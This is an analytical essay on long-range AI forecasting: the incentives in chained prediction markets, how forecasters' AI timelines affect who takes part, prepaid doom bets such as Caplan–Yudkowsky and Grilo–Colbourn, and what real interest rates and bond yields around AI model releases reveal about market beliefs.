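Traders might see that correction coming and act earlier. In the final year they would sell "yes" down to 8 cents, where the one-year band stops them. In the second year they would sell down to 12 cents because they expect 8 the next year, and in the first year down to 16 because they expect 12. But they would also stop at 16 cents in a single three-year market, as the table shows. The commenter was right that a chain by itself produces no fairer price than one long contract, even when every trader reasons perfectly.

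The reply was that a chain of yearly contracts can still reward people if the price moves part of the way each year. Suppose "yes" starts at 10 cents and a trader thinks the probability is 40 percent. The trader spends $100 on 1,000 contracts. If the next year's contract opens at 20 cents, the trader collects $200 and buys 1,000 more. If the third opens at 30 cents, the trader collects $300 and buys another 1,000, which by the trader's estimate have a 40 percent chance of paying $1,000. The expected final value is $400, but the trader has tripled the original $100 before anyone knows the answer.

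So a chain is profitable if other traders move toward the buyer's view within a year or so. How far they must move depends on the price. A "yes" bought at 10 cents needs to rise by only half a cent to earn 5 percent. A "no" bought at 80 cents has to rise to 84, which means "yes" must fall from 20 cents to 16. Chains should therefore be better at raising prices that are much too low than at lowering the inflated prices of unlikely disasters. Traders could make the same profits by reselling an ordinary long contract if they could find buyers, but a chain guarantees them a sale each year.

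If a question settles when AGI arrives, nobody knows in advance which year that will be. Suppose the price of "yes" stays at 20 cents until then, and the trader still believes the probability of "yes" is 3 percent. By betting against "yes", the trader expects to earn 21 percent in the year AGI arrives and nothing in any other year. To match an investment that returns 5 percent a year, the trader must think AGI has at least a 24 percent chance of arriving within the year. Until traders think the chance is that high, the wrong price can persist even if they all know it is wrong.

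*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* describes something similar in Manifold markets that may never settle. In a market on whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, the price often followed the opinions of a few prominent traders, because people could profit only by guessing how others would trade. A chain's final settlement connects it to the truth, but only distantly. Paying interest on the stakes would strengthen that connection. The trader in the 20-cent example would then lose nothing during the years the price was stuck, and would have a reason to sell from the start.

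### No record to learn from

Frequent settlement also gives good forecasters more influence on later prices, because they end up with more money to trade, while bad forecasters run out or leave. A skilled trader who gains 2 percent a month and reinvests it has nearly eleven times as much money after ten years. If the market settles only once, at the end of the decade, that trader has the same influence as an unskilled one throughout. The 2019 commenter added that a single settlement reduces the reward for becoming a better forecaster, since people can use the skill only once.

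A single settled question is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose one forecaster gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 60 percent. On one question, the better forecaster beats the other 28 percent of the time, loses 18 percent of the time, and otherwise ties. After 100 unrelated questions, the better forecaster is ahead about 92 percent of the time. Settling 100 questions together when AGI arrives would give a sponsor less information, because many of the answers will depend on how that one event turned out. The results would also come too late to improve the forecasts.

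The play-money site PlayMoney planned to give more weight to long-range forecasts from people who had done well on short-range ones. This gives forecasters a track record to be judged by, but it helps only if short-range skill carries over to questions about a world transformed by advanced AI.

A chain would produce results every year, but those results would measure how well people predicted the next year's price. In the chain that stayed at 20 cents, the trader who correctly put the probability at 3 percent earned nothing for two years. A sponsor choosing forecasters by their profits would have dropped that trader before the final contract settled.

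## Beliefs about timelines and who takes part

Forecasters build a record only on the questions they choose to answer, and for a deferred question that choice depends on what they believe about AI. The prize is worth having only if advanced AI arrives before the questions expire, the forecaster lives to collect the money, and money still buys something the forecaster wants. People disagree about all three, so a $10,000 prize is worth much more to some forecasters than to others.

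Suppose a tournament pays out only if advanced AI arrives within 30 years, and two groups of equal size might enter. Members of the first group think there is a 75 percent chance that AI arrives in time and an 80 percent chance that they will survive it, and they are sure that money will still be useful. They therefore put the probability of a useful payment at 0.75 × 0.80, or 60 percent. Members of the second group agree about survival but think there is only a 25 percent chance that AI arrives in time and a 50 percent chance that money will still be useful. They put the probability of a useful payment at 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 10 percent.

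On whether a foundation's safety method will work, the first group's answer is 70 percent and the second group's is 30 percent. If everyone worked equally hard, the pooled answer would be 50 percent. If effort is proportional to expected reward, it is

(0.60 × 70 + 0.10 × 30) / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 64 percent.

Everyone in this example reports their true beliefs, but one group supplies more of the answers. Outcome-dependent weights, by contrast, change the answer each person gives. Effort could mean hours of research, the number of questions answered or, in a market, the money staked.

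In practice, many people will either enter or stay away. Suppose careful work takes a week, which everyone values at $500, and adds $1,000 to a forecaster's winnings if the payment is useful. The first group expects $600 and enters. The second expects $100 and stays away, so the pooled answer is the first group's 70 percent. To bring in the second group, the sponsor would have to raise the $1,000 to at least $5,000.

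A sponsor who knows how large each group is can partly correct the balance. If 60 people from the first group and 10 from the second answer, counting each of the 10 six times brings the average back to 50 percent. But this weighting makes the average less precise. The 70 answers are worth only about 34 equally weighted ones by the usual formula, which divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. The correction also assumes that the 10 who answered think like the 50 who didn't, and it is impossible if nobody from the second group answered.

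The three beliefs can also offset one another. Someone who expects AI soon may also expect it to be dangerous. If they see a 90 percent chance that it arrives in time and a 60 percent chance that they survive, they have a 54 percent chance of being paid by their own estimate. Someone with longer timelines might put those chances at 55 and 95 percent, which gives about 52 percent. Someone who expects AI soon and expects to die of it has the least reason to enter, but a sponsor of safety research would particularly want to hear that person's reasoning.

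Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur* is a market on when most AI researchers will agree that a superintelligent AI exists. Its answers include each year up to 2040, "some year after 2040", and AGI ending humanity first. One trader complained that the extinction answer had "no financial incentive behind it", and expected rational pessimists to buy "after 2040" instead, because in most futures where humanity survives, AI comes late.

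Suppose a pessimist assigns 60 percent to extinction, 30 percent to "after 2040" and 10 percent to the earlier years. Winnings matter only in the 40 percent of cases without extinction, so this trader would pay up to 0.30/0.40, or 75 cents, for "after 2040". Anyone reading the price would then mistake someone who expects extinction for someone who expects AI to take a long time. Another trader replied that people can profit from the extinction answer before the market resolves, by buying it and selling after others push the price up. That is true, but it rewards correctly guessing what other traders will do. The comments are evidence that some traders understood the incentive, but we can't tell from them how many acted on it. The 32 percent price of "after 2040" could equally reflect sincere beliefs in long timelines.

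A scheme that does not depend on AI arriving can instead attract people who expect less change from AI. In a discussion of Metaculus' long-range AI forecasts, one commenter argued that people who expect AGI to transform everything have the least use for points afterwards, and so leave the questions to others. The reply was that Metaculus users do not stake their points, and that most of its top forecasters know the arguments anyway. Forecasters therefore do not have to lock up points, but they still have to find forecasting worth their time.

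### One question, many arrival dates

Cancelling a question if AI does not arrive in time preserves respondents' incentive to answer honestly, because the chance of cancellation, like any other risk that the question never resolves, reduces the expected reward for every possible answer by the same proportion. It also weakens their incentive to work hard, so someone who gives AI a 5 percent chance of arriving in time has little reason to put effort into an answer.

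This holds exactly only if the payment is worth the same whenever AI arrives. If forecasters value later payments less, their reports shift towards the probability they give for early arrival. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 20, and gives the method a 20 percent chance in the early case and 60 percent in the late one. The honest report is 40 percent. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the late payment is worth 24 percent as much as the early one, and the report with the highest expected value falls to 28 percent.

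Even perfectly patient forecasters may be thinking of different worlds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the expert's middle estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. On the same assumption, a question about the world five years after AGI has only a 50 percent chance, by this expert's estimates, of referring to a year between 2044 and 2070.

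Metaculus counts the five years in its *Five Years After AGI* series from AGI's arrival, so the problem affects the energy question described earlier. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year without AGI, the world would use nearly 50 percent more energy in 2050 than in 2030. Two people who agreed completely about AGI's effect on energy use could therefore give very different figures if one expected AGI in 2030 and the other in 2050.

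The table gives four forecasters' views on whether the safety method will work. Each answers a single question that does not mention the date.

| Forecaster | If AI arrives by 2035 | If it arrives later | Chance of arrival by 2035 | Answer to the single question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 90% | 24% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 10% | 56% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| D | 60% | 20% | 50% | 40% |

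A and B agree about the method in both worlds, but their answers differ by 32 points because they disagree about when AI will arrive. C and D give the same answer and agree about the date, but they disagree about the method in both worlds. The average of A's and B's answers is 40 percent, a figure neither of them believes is right for either world. If AI arrives in 2032, the foundation should have been using 20 percent.

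Asking separately for each range of dates solves this. A sponsor could ask about arrival by 2035, from 2036 to 2045, and from 2046 to 2056, and cancel the two versions that turn out not to apply. A and B would then visibly agree. However, splitting 60 forecasters into three groups of 20, one for each version, makes each average less precise. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 25 points, the standard error rises from about 3 points with 60 answers to almost 6 with 20.

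All 60 could answer all three versions instead, but that takes longer, and at most one version will earn them anything. A forecaster who sees a 10 percent chance that AI arrives in the last period has only a tenth of the usual incentive to think about the late version. The early version would therefore get its most careful answers from people with short timelines, and the late version from people with long ones. Assigning forecasters to versions at random would balance the numbers in each group but not how much effort people put into their answers.

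A simpler method is to ask each person the single question and their timeline. For A and B, the sponsor can then solve 0.9x + 0.1y = 24 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 56, which puts the outcome's probability at 20 percent if AI arrives early and 60 percent if it arrives late. This works only if A and B agree on everything except the date. It can't separate the two probabilities for C and D, because their timelines are identical.

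### How timelines go with other beliefs

Self-selection matters most when people who disagree about timelines also disagree about the question being forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. The researchers asked for forecasts of the US economy overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. They then identified the sources of variation in the economists' forecasts.

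For economic growth in the years up to 2030, about 79 percent of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and another 5 percent came from uncertainty about which scenario would happen. Disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for 0.3 percent. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within a given scenario accounted for 39.7 percent and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2 percent.

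Karger and colleagues also compared people who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability with everyone else. Among economists, the median forecast for annual growth around 2050, if rapid progress happened, was 4.0 percent in the first group and 3.3 percent in the second, and the groups' answers overlapped heavily. If the first group did six times as much work, as in the opening example, the average of these two medians, weighted by work, would rise only from about 3.7 to 3.9 percent. On questions like this one, self-selection might distort the results too little to matter.

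That reassurance may not carry over to deferred questions. The scenarios described what AI could do in 2030, with no date for the arrival of advanced AI, and the outcomes were familiar statistics that economists know how to forecast from past values. Nobody has comparable historical data on the success of safety methods. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could both accept the "rapid" label but imagine AI with different abilities, so some disagreement about AI would be counted as disagreement about economics. They think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenario in the same way, with faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also note that the sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations.

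Experts disagree more on some other questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts on AI's abilities, use and effects. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51 percent of the variation, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10 percent. The pooled answer to a question like that could depend heavily on who takes part. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small, so a sponsor cannot balance the opinions just by inviting a mix of professions.

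Both projects measured beliefs about AI progress indirectly, by asking which scenario a panel of experts would later choose as the best match, so a forecaster's answer is an imperfect guide to their own timeline. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the forum user titotal, argues that LEAP respondents probably misread this question. It recommends asking directly about the probability of progress instead, and adding further questions that can be scored. LEAP's organisers corrected their description of the question but maintained that the major findings stood.

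Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a stronger pattern in attitudes to danger. Of 111 AI specialists, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, a view that was highly correlated with others in the survey. On a five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 3.18 for that statement and 3.27 for the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, while safety researchers averaged 1.86 and 1.57. The two groups would probably disagree both about whether a deferred prize will ever be paid and about the survival questions it covers. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and the survey measured agreement rather than probabilities.

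### Who volunteers

For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) ran an open survey around the end of 2024 on how AI would progress in 2025. Most of the 421 respondents found it through social media and an AI newsletter. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

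In 2023, Katja Grace surveyed thousands of researchers who had published on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives their median estimate for a similar milestone as a 50 percent chance by 2047, 17 years later than the volunteers' median. It recommends looking at this wider group to reduce selection effects.

Self-selection explains only part of the gap. The volunteers answered a year later, after fast progress, and wording has a large effect. The published researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116 when asked about every occupation becoming fully automatable. The definition in the volunteer survey is also ambiguous. Epoch AI took it to include robotics, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as covering only mental tasks.

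Volunteers who expected such machines before 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores on AI benchmarks a year ahead. Epoch AI points out that the two views need not go together, since someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still doubt that this brings human-level AI much closer. Neither group was significantly more accurate, so the survey gives a sponsor no reason to favor forecasters with short or long timelines.

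Every question was optional, so people could also choose which ones to answer. About 380 answered the first, on machine-learning research tasks, and 317 answered the last two, on company revenue and public concern. Fatigue could explain the drop as easily as lack of interest.

Surveys of insiders have a similar problem. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who answered in February 2026. A commenter on it noted that someone who thinks AGI is very far away is less likely to become a leader in AI safety. People who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend the summit where the respondents gathered.

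Paying people for their time does not guarantee a balanced group either. Karger and colleagues offered experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work, and 147 of the 4,866 they contacted, about 3 percent, completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results. However, no weighting can correct for differences in timelines, because nobody knows the timelines of the experts who declined.

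These studies show that volunteers can differ greatly from a wider group of researchers, but not that expected payment is the reason. The volunteers were forecasting events due within a year, and the paid experts earned an hourly fee, so neither group had to decide whether a prize payable after AGI was worth working for. It is reasonable to infer from ordinary incentives that people work less when they expect a smaller reward, but the 64 percent in the opening example depends on an assumed strength of that effect. A sponsor could measure the effect by asking a large group for their timelines, then offering a random half a fee now and the rest a prize after AGI. If fewer people accepted the prize than the fee, and the difference was mainly among those with long timelines, expected payment would be the likely cause.

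### Doubt about AGI or the long wait

In the 2019 discussion of post-AGI judging, Gooen thought that needing forecasters to believe AGI would arrive in time was an even bigger problem than the risk that they would be dead or have no use for money. A critic agreed that this was a problem but thought it was tractable to require everyone to assume short timelines. The critic saw no workable solution to the years of delay or the chance that questions would never resolve.

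A sponsor could carry out the critic's suggestion in two ways. It could recruit only people who already expect AGI soon, who would be motivated but would form the lopsided pool described above. Or it could tell everyone to answer as if AGI will arrive soon. A conditional question does this without making answers less honest, but people who privately doubt the assumption still expect the question to be cancelled, so the prize is worth less to them and they will do less work on it.

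The Forecasting Research Institute's figures allow a rough comparison between doubt that AGI will arrive and the delay before it does. Interpolating between the median expert's dates gives AGI about a 48 percent chance of arriving within 30 years and, if it does, a middle estimate of about 15 years from now. The doubt cuts the expected reward to 48 percent of its face value. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a 15-year wait cuts it by the same proportion again, leaving about 23 cents on the dollar. At 10 percent a year, the wait alone cuts the reward to 24 percent, which makes delay the larger obstacle, as the critic argues.

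Both obstacles depend on the forecaster's timeline. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in five years expects to lose nothing to cancellation and, discounting at 5 percent a year, only 22 percent of the prize's value to waiting. That person may find a deferred prize worth working for, while a colleague who expects AGI in the 2050s faces a long wait and a good chance of cancellation. The delay that the critic thought unworkable would therefore matter less to the critic's preferred participants, but a sponsor who relied on them would hear mostly from people with short timelines. Any part of the reward that the sponsor can pay before AGI arrives is worth about the same to both kinds of forecaster.

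## Paying before the outcome: bets, loans and interest rates

One way to reward a forecaster before advanced AI arrives is to pay them first and have them repay more if they turn out to be wrong. Someone who correctly bets on the end of the world can't collect the winnings afterward, but being paid first lets them use the money beforehand. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030.

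The bet also needs very little judging. Under its terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface, so anyone still alive to settle the bet knows who won. If either man dies, his heirs take his place.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a borrower normally pays a real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) of r a year. A loan of $100 in 2017 then costs 100(1 + r)^13 dollars in 2030. Under the bet, Yudkowsky repays $200, but only if the world survives. If the probability of doom is p, his average repayment is 200(1 − p), and the bet costs the same as the loan when

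p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

At a real rate of 2 percent, the loan costs $129 and the break-even probability is about 35 percent. At 4 percent, the loan costs $167 and the break-even probability is about 17 percent. At 5.5 percent, the loan would cost $200 anyway, so the break-even probability is zero. Caplan therefore described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

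The formula assumes that the borrower must repay the loan whatever happens. But lenders can't collect after the end of the world either, as Scott Sumner pointed out in the comments when he asked whether he would still have to pay back his mortgage. Someone who could borrow at 2 percent would owe $129 if the world survived and nothing if it ended, so the loan would be better than the bet at every probability of doom. The 35 percent figure therefore applies to someone who has no cheaper loan or savings to draw on but would consider $129 in 2030 a fair price for $100 now, leaving doom aside.

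Caplan's willingness to bet is even weaker evidence of what he believes. If he would otherwise have invested the $100 at 2 percent, the end of the world would have made that investment worthless too, so he only has to worry about Yudkowsky defaulting. At that rate, he should accept the bet if he thinks a surviving Yudkowsky is at least 65 percent likely to pay. Caplan said he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect in any of those cases.

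Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted someone with Caplan's record to bet on human survival.

### Greg Colbourn's two bets

Greg Colbourn, who thinks AI may well kill everyone within a few years, has taken the pessimist's side in two bets. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the larger one. Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses in January 2028. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes the smaller one. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn must pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January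 2030.

| Bet | Time to repayment | Real interest rate if the world survives | Break-even probability of doom at a 2% borrowing rate | At a 10% borrowing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% | 35% | 0% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 years | 21% | 46% | 29% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | Just under 4 years | At least 19% | 46% | 27% |

Colbourn told Grilo that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of causing doom. He later put his chance of never having to repay at about 50 percent, slightly above the break-even figure at a 2 percent borrowing rate. But he had two other reasons to accept the bet. He expected his investments to more than double before repayment was due, and he thought a donation to PauseAI would do far more than twice as much good in 2024 as in 2028. Either reason could have justified the bet at a much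 lower probability of doom.

Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million and worried mainly about not being repaid. Invested in shares earning a real 5 percent a year, the €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by January 2028. To do at least as well, Grilo needed to expect to receive 60 percent of the €20,000, and expected 90 percent.

### What the pessimist gives up

Commenters on Grilo's bet raised Sumner's objection again. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 at a high interest rate, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10 percent, but the rate might go above 15 percent and he might lose the collateral. He also said he mainly wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said,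 which a private loan would not do.

His answer explains why he took the bet, but it makes his beliefs harder to infer from it. If the publicity was worth €2,000 to him, the break-even probability at a 2 percent borrowing rate falls from 46 percent to 35 percent. One commenter thought that people who use bets for publicity make all bets worse evidence of what the bettors believe. Bets that are small compared with the bettor's income are also weak evidence. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post said that a trivial amount spread over 13 years was hardly a costly way to show sincerity.

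The pessimist must also be able to repay. Suppose someone with €20,000 in savings takes €10,000 from an optimist and locks up the €20,000 to guarantee repayment. They can now spend €10,000 before the deadline, but without the bet they could have spent all €20,000. A pessimist who wants to use money before it becomes useless is better off spending their own savings. The bet can help someone who expects to repay out of future income, or who plans to keep some savings in case the world survives. Colbourn, for example, intended to keep about half his money. If the pessimist does not lock up the repayment, the optimist has to trust them to repay.

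That trust is harder to justify when the pessimist is more afraid. One commenter argued that a person who is almost certain of doom has good reason to spend everything on preventing it, and to deal with the damage to their reputation if they survive. Colbourn replied that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger from AI. Another commenter was willing to bet if Colbourn offered something like a building as security, but Colbourn had heard that a court would not enforce such a contract. People may also forget smaller bets. A reader of the 2017 post thought that the value of Caplan's bet depended mostly on whether both men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle.

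A pessimist can also be right about AI and still lose the bet, when the catastrophe comes after the deadline. If AI kills everyone in 2032, Yudkowsky will have repaid Caplan two years earlier. Someone who thinks doom is 60 percent likely in the long run may give it only a 30 percent chance before the deadline, and the bet depends on that lower figure. Colbourn would have been more comfortable with five years, but he made an exception and accepted the 2027 deadline to get the first bet of this kind agreed.

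### Why a few bets do not make a market

An accepted bet shows at most that one person's probability is above or below some figure, and that figure depends on the person's borrowing terms and other motives. Unlike a market price, it doesn't combine many people's views. After Grilo's announcement, several readers offered to bet against Colbourn on similar terms. In a market, those offers would have competed, and pessimists could soon have got the same money for a smaller repayment. Instead, Caplan offered Colbourn the same two-to-one ratio in 2026 that he had offered Yudkowsky in 2017, although the time to repayment had shrunk from 13 years to less than four.

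A sponsor could learn more by offering many people $100 now in return for a larger repayment later, for example $120, $150, $200 or $300, and recording the largest repayment each person would accept. The sponsor would still have to ask what each person pays to borrow, and to collect the debts.

The prepaid bet can be adapted to any outcome that would make money useless. Someone who expects advanced AI to make everybody rich could take $100 now and repay $200 only if it does not. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post described a bet with Yudkowsky that comes closer to a question about what happens after AI arrives. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he gives that combination less than a 1 percent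 chance. But the bet does not show whether he thinks it unlikely because he expects such an AI to destroy the world or because he doubts that anyone will build one.

### The same trade in the bond market

People who want to spend their money before advanced AI arrives can borrow from a bank or sell their bonds, without having to find someone like Caplan. If enough of them do so, less money is available to lend and interest rates rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates should therefore rise whether people expect AI to bring extinction or explosive economic growth. People have no reason to save if they are about to die, and little reason if they are about to become rich and need the money more today. The latest version, from June 2026, is titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

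The argument rests on a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth in consumption, and ρ (rho) is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not be alive. The last term, σ (sigma), is how strongly people prefer steady spending to having little now and a lot later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1 in the January 2023 blog post that first made the argument. Setting σ at 1 assumes that each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction, as in the earlier discussion of the value of winnings. With these values, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent.

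Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds roughly one percentage point to ρ. A 35 percent chance of extinction over 13 years is about 3.3 percent a year. Adding that to a real rate of 2 percent gives 5.3 percent, close to the 5.5 percent of the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet.

Caplan thinks people who fear AI would borrow massively to enjoy their final years if they took their own view seriously, and he says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. The Ramsey rule suggests a milder response. Suppose someone sees a 10 percent chance of extinction every year, otherwise discounts the future at 1 percent a year (ρ), and can borrow or save at a real 3 percent. They should plan to spend about 8 percent less each year than the year before. They would spend more now and save less because of the risk, but still keep something for the years they may live to see.

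Some evidence suggests that people invest less in their future when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy and people began to save more and spend more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on whether the risk of human extinction affects interest rates.

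### How high interest rates should be

A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it to the end, so a lower price means a higher yield. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in T years, and investors see a probability P that AI will make extra money almost worthless before then, through extinction or abundance. The bond is then worth 1 − P times as much to them, and its yield rises by about −ln(1 − P)/T.

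| Chance that AI makes extra money worthless before the bond pays | Added to the yield of a 5-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 5.8 points | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 13.9 points | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Inflation-protected US government bonds give a direct measure of real yields. At the end of 2022, the real yield was 1.6 percent on both 10-year and 30-year bonds. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong.

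Real yields have risen considerably since then. On 23 November 2026 they were 2.58 percent for five years, 2.78 percent for ten and 3.19 percent for thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German finance site aktiencheck.de. If these yields came entirely from the prospect of AI making money worthless, investors would be giving that a 12 percent chance within five years, 24 percent within ten and 61 percent within thirty. The true chances investors assign are probably much lower, since they usually want some real return for reasons unrelated to AI. But these estimates are not strict upper limits, because yields without AI might be negative. The 10-year real yield was below −1 percent as recently as March 2022.

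These figures are hard to reconcile with Colbourn's view, but they are compatible with the Metaculus forecast of a first general AI system in November 2030. An AI could meet that question's criteria and leave money nearly as useful as before.

It is also unclear how much of the rise since 2022 is due to AI. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Borrowing to build data centres can push up interest rates even if savers expect nothing unusual from AI. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits. When AI investments fell sharply in early November 2026, long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks would have expected them to fall if AI had been keeping them high. One week is a weak test, especially since investors also expected the US central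 bank to raise its interest rate in December.

### Bond yields when new models come out

Economists can try to isolate the effect of AI by looking at how yields change around news about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger.

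Instead, average yields on some US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point from 30 trading days before a model release to 30 trading days after it. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had already tried some of the models.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance would produce such a pattern. In one test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. In another, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. They also allowed for having tested many kinds of bond. Using 15 trading days on each side of a release, they got p-values of 0.04 from the random dates and 0.08 from the shifted yields, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. With 30 trading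 days on each side, they got 0.13 and 0.15, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

The results are stronger when the analysis accounts for how each release changed expectations about AGI. The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 of the dates and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 dates when the forecast moved earlier (p = 0.007, using the random dates and the shorter window). They still fell when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, although the decline was no longer statistically significant when they dropped some combinations of two or three.

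A simple version of the theory behind the Ramsey rule implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines total 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. It would be strange for investors to become that much more doubtful about growth over three years of rapid AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi find the sizes surprising and the model's assumptions implausible, so they look for other explanations.

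A change in investors' estimates of the chance of an extreme outcome cannot alone explain the movement in bond prices. Extinction would make ordinary bonds and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should leave the ratio between their prices the same, but that ratio moved for long-term bonds.

The result also depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about a tenth of a point around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the average change was close to zero. Forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved in similar ways around both. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic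 news. Andrews and Farboodi's results changed little when they added Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly release open models, but Björkegren included more companies and more of their open releases.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The US government's creditors may benefit from faster growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that when the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises but most government spending does not. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, and that yields on ordinary bonds would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully accounted for it. Investors who see a new AI model as good news for growth would then accept a lower yield because they consider the debt safer. Kung and colleagues warn that Congress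 could give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

If this were the main explanation, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen when the models came out. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price. They could check only five-year insurance, but five-year yields did fall around the releases.

Another possibility is that the people who set the price of safe bonds do not expect to share in the gains. In Caleb Maresca's models, the prospect of advanced AI can push interest rates up or down. In the earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI takes over people's work, and each household controls a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete for wealth before AI arrives, which raises one-year interest rates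 to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

In the later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards owners of risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to have less to spend in future, even though the economy is growing fast, so they will lend at a lower rate.

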